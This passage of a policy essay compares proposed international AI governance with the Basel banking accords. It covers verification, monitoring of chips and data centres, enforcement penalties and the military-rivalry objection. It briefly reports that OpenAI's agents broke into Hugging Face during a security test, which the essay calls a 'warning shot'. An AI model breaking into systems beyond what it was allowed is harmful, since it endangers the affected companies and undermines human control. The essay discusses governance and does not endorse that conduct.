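| Basel Accord | Largely | Yes, 8 percent | By national supervisors, with peer reviews since 2012 | Informal, through markets and access to them |
| Technoprudential board | A scientific panel would seek one | Not yet | Audits of models, checks on chips and data centres | Wanted, but not specified |
| Bailey's letter | Cyber risk to finance | No | None proposed for developers | None |
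| Lagarde's model | Financial crises | No | Only suggested by the nuclear comparison | Only suggested by the nuclear comparison |
| Manchester Compact | Loss of human control | Draft standards due | Independent experts | None announced |

In the 1980s bank supervisors agreed that capital was falling while risks were growing. Governments are further apart on AI. Two days after Bailey's letter, the G20 had a text, *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), which opens with productivity, competitiveness and growth. A scientific panel could help governments agree on the facts, but not on which of them should give something up. Bailey's problem is narrower than Burnham's and probably easier for governments to treat as a common one, since every G20 country has banks that hackers could attack.

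The 8 percent rule was crude, but supervisors could calculate whether a bank had met it. The AI proposals don't yet include a comparable test. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, is due to publish draft standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. It has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A regulator could easily check whether a company had reported an incident within a day, but not whether people could stop a future model.

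Monitoring was weak in banking too. According to BIS's *History of the Basel Committee*, the committee's programme for reviewing members' rules began in 2012, more than two decades after the Accord. In 2014 reviewers judged the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant", the second-worst of four grades, but the EU faced no penalty.

Bremmer and Suleyman suggest monitoring advanced chips and the data centres that use them, which could reveal a large training run. But as they acknowledge, running a trained model takes far fewer chips than training it, so these checks would be much less useful once copies had spread. Lagarde's nuclear comparison has the same weakness, because a stolen model is only a file and inspectors cannot weigh it as they can uranium. The 1968 nuclear treaty also divided the world into five recognised nuclear powers and everyone else. A similar treaty for AI could leave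 Europe permanently dependent on American or Chinese models.

Punishment is the condition the proposals address least. Bremmer and Suleyman want leaving the system to be "costly enough to deter noncompliance" but do not say what the penalty would be or who would impose it. *Technoprudentialism* (2023), a companion paper from Bremmer's consulting firm, Eurasia Group, describes financial bodies as operating largely above normal politics and expresses the hope that AI governance could do the same. The Basel Accord is a poor example of operating above politics if Oatley and Nabors are right that American market power secured it.

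A large market could still provide leverage. The EU can fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover for breaking the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, even if they are based elsewhere, and few developers would want to give up European customers. Britain has less leverage. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that its plan needs the support of the United States and China. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek international agreement before introducing its own AI law. Congress took a similar approach to bank capital, but American regulators had already drafted detailed rules when they sought partners.

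### Is banking a fair precedent?

One objection is that banking rules followed crises that several countries had shared. The Basel Committee was formed in 1974, after Bankhaus Herstatt failed. The Latin American debt crisis led to the first Accord, and the crisis of 2007–09 led to much stricter rules. AI has had no comparable disaster. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security test, and The National (2026) reports that OpenAI called this a "warning shot". Bailey wrote that he had learned from recent events how many countries lack procedures for managing the release of advanced models. But a break-in at one company is unlikely to push governments to act as strongly as a banking collapse would.

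However, *How Banking Crises Drive Capital Regulation* names the globalisation of finance, rather than crises, as the main driver of change in the years before the first Accord. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also point to the Montreal Protocol of 1987, in which countries agreed to cut the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The countries acted on a scientific warning, before the damage had caused a widespread health crisis. It helped that few companies made the chemicals, that replacements were on the way, and that the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out. AI also has few leading developers, but they have no harmless substitute for more capable models.

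A second objection is that governments weaken financial rules once the crisis has faded. The United States loosened the Volcker rule in 2018, 2019 and 2020. Britain raised the size at which banks must ring-fence, scrapped its bonus cap, and in October 2025 roughly halved the deferral period for the most senior bankers' bonuses, to four years. Voters can see what a rule costs each year, but not the crisis it may have prevented. Some changes may still be sensible, since a rule's costs can exceed its benefits. But the Financial Stability Board (2025) warned that countries had not fully carried out the G20's reforms, which left the system vulnerable.

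Competition between countries speeds up the weakening of bank capital rules. In January 2025 the Bank of England delayed the last part of the post-crisis capital rules until 2027 to see what the United States would do. The EU twice postponed its new rules for trading, also citing uncertainty about American plans. These delays are the two-country game in reverse, because one country's hesitation gives the others a reason to wait. Christie, in *Basel Under Siege*, asks whether an American retreat from the Basel standards would end the level playing field.

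The hardest objection is military. A country with lax banking rules gains some business, but one that ignores limits on AI might gain power over its rivals. Suppose that being the only lax country in the game is worth 30 instead of 15. Breaking the agreement then brings 26 (30 − 4), while keeping it brings 9, so the penalty has to be more than 17 rather than more than 2. If inspectors detect only half of all violations, it has to be more than 34. Few penalties short of war are that large. A government can also hide a training run more easily than a bank can hide its market share.

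Bremmer and Suleyman accept that Washington and Beijing both see AI as a contest in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In Marquez and Dell'Ariccia's model, countries are more likely to accept a common regulator when they are similar and their financial systems are closely linked. This is also discouraging, because the United States and China are very different, and the United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips.

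Military rivals sometimes agree to limits. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite a 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union restricted defences against each other's missiles. Each side feared that the other's defences would set off a more expensive and dangerous race, and each could see large missile sites from space. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

The military objection also applies more to some rules than to others. A country gives up almost no military advantage by requiring its banks to have a backup for their AI supplier, or by sharing reports of accidents involving commercial models. Rivals could agree on such rules first and check each other's compliance with little effort. Limits on the most capable models would address worse dangers, but a government worried about its rivals would also be most tempted to break them.
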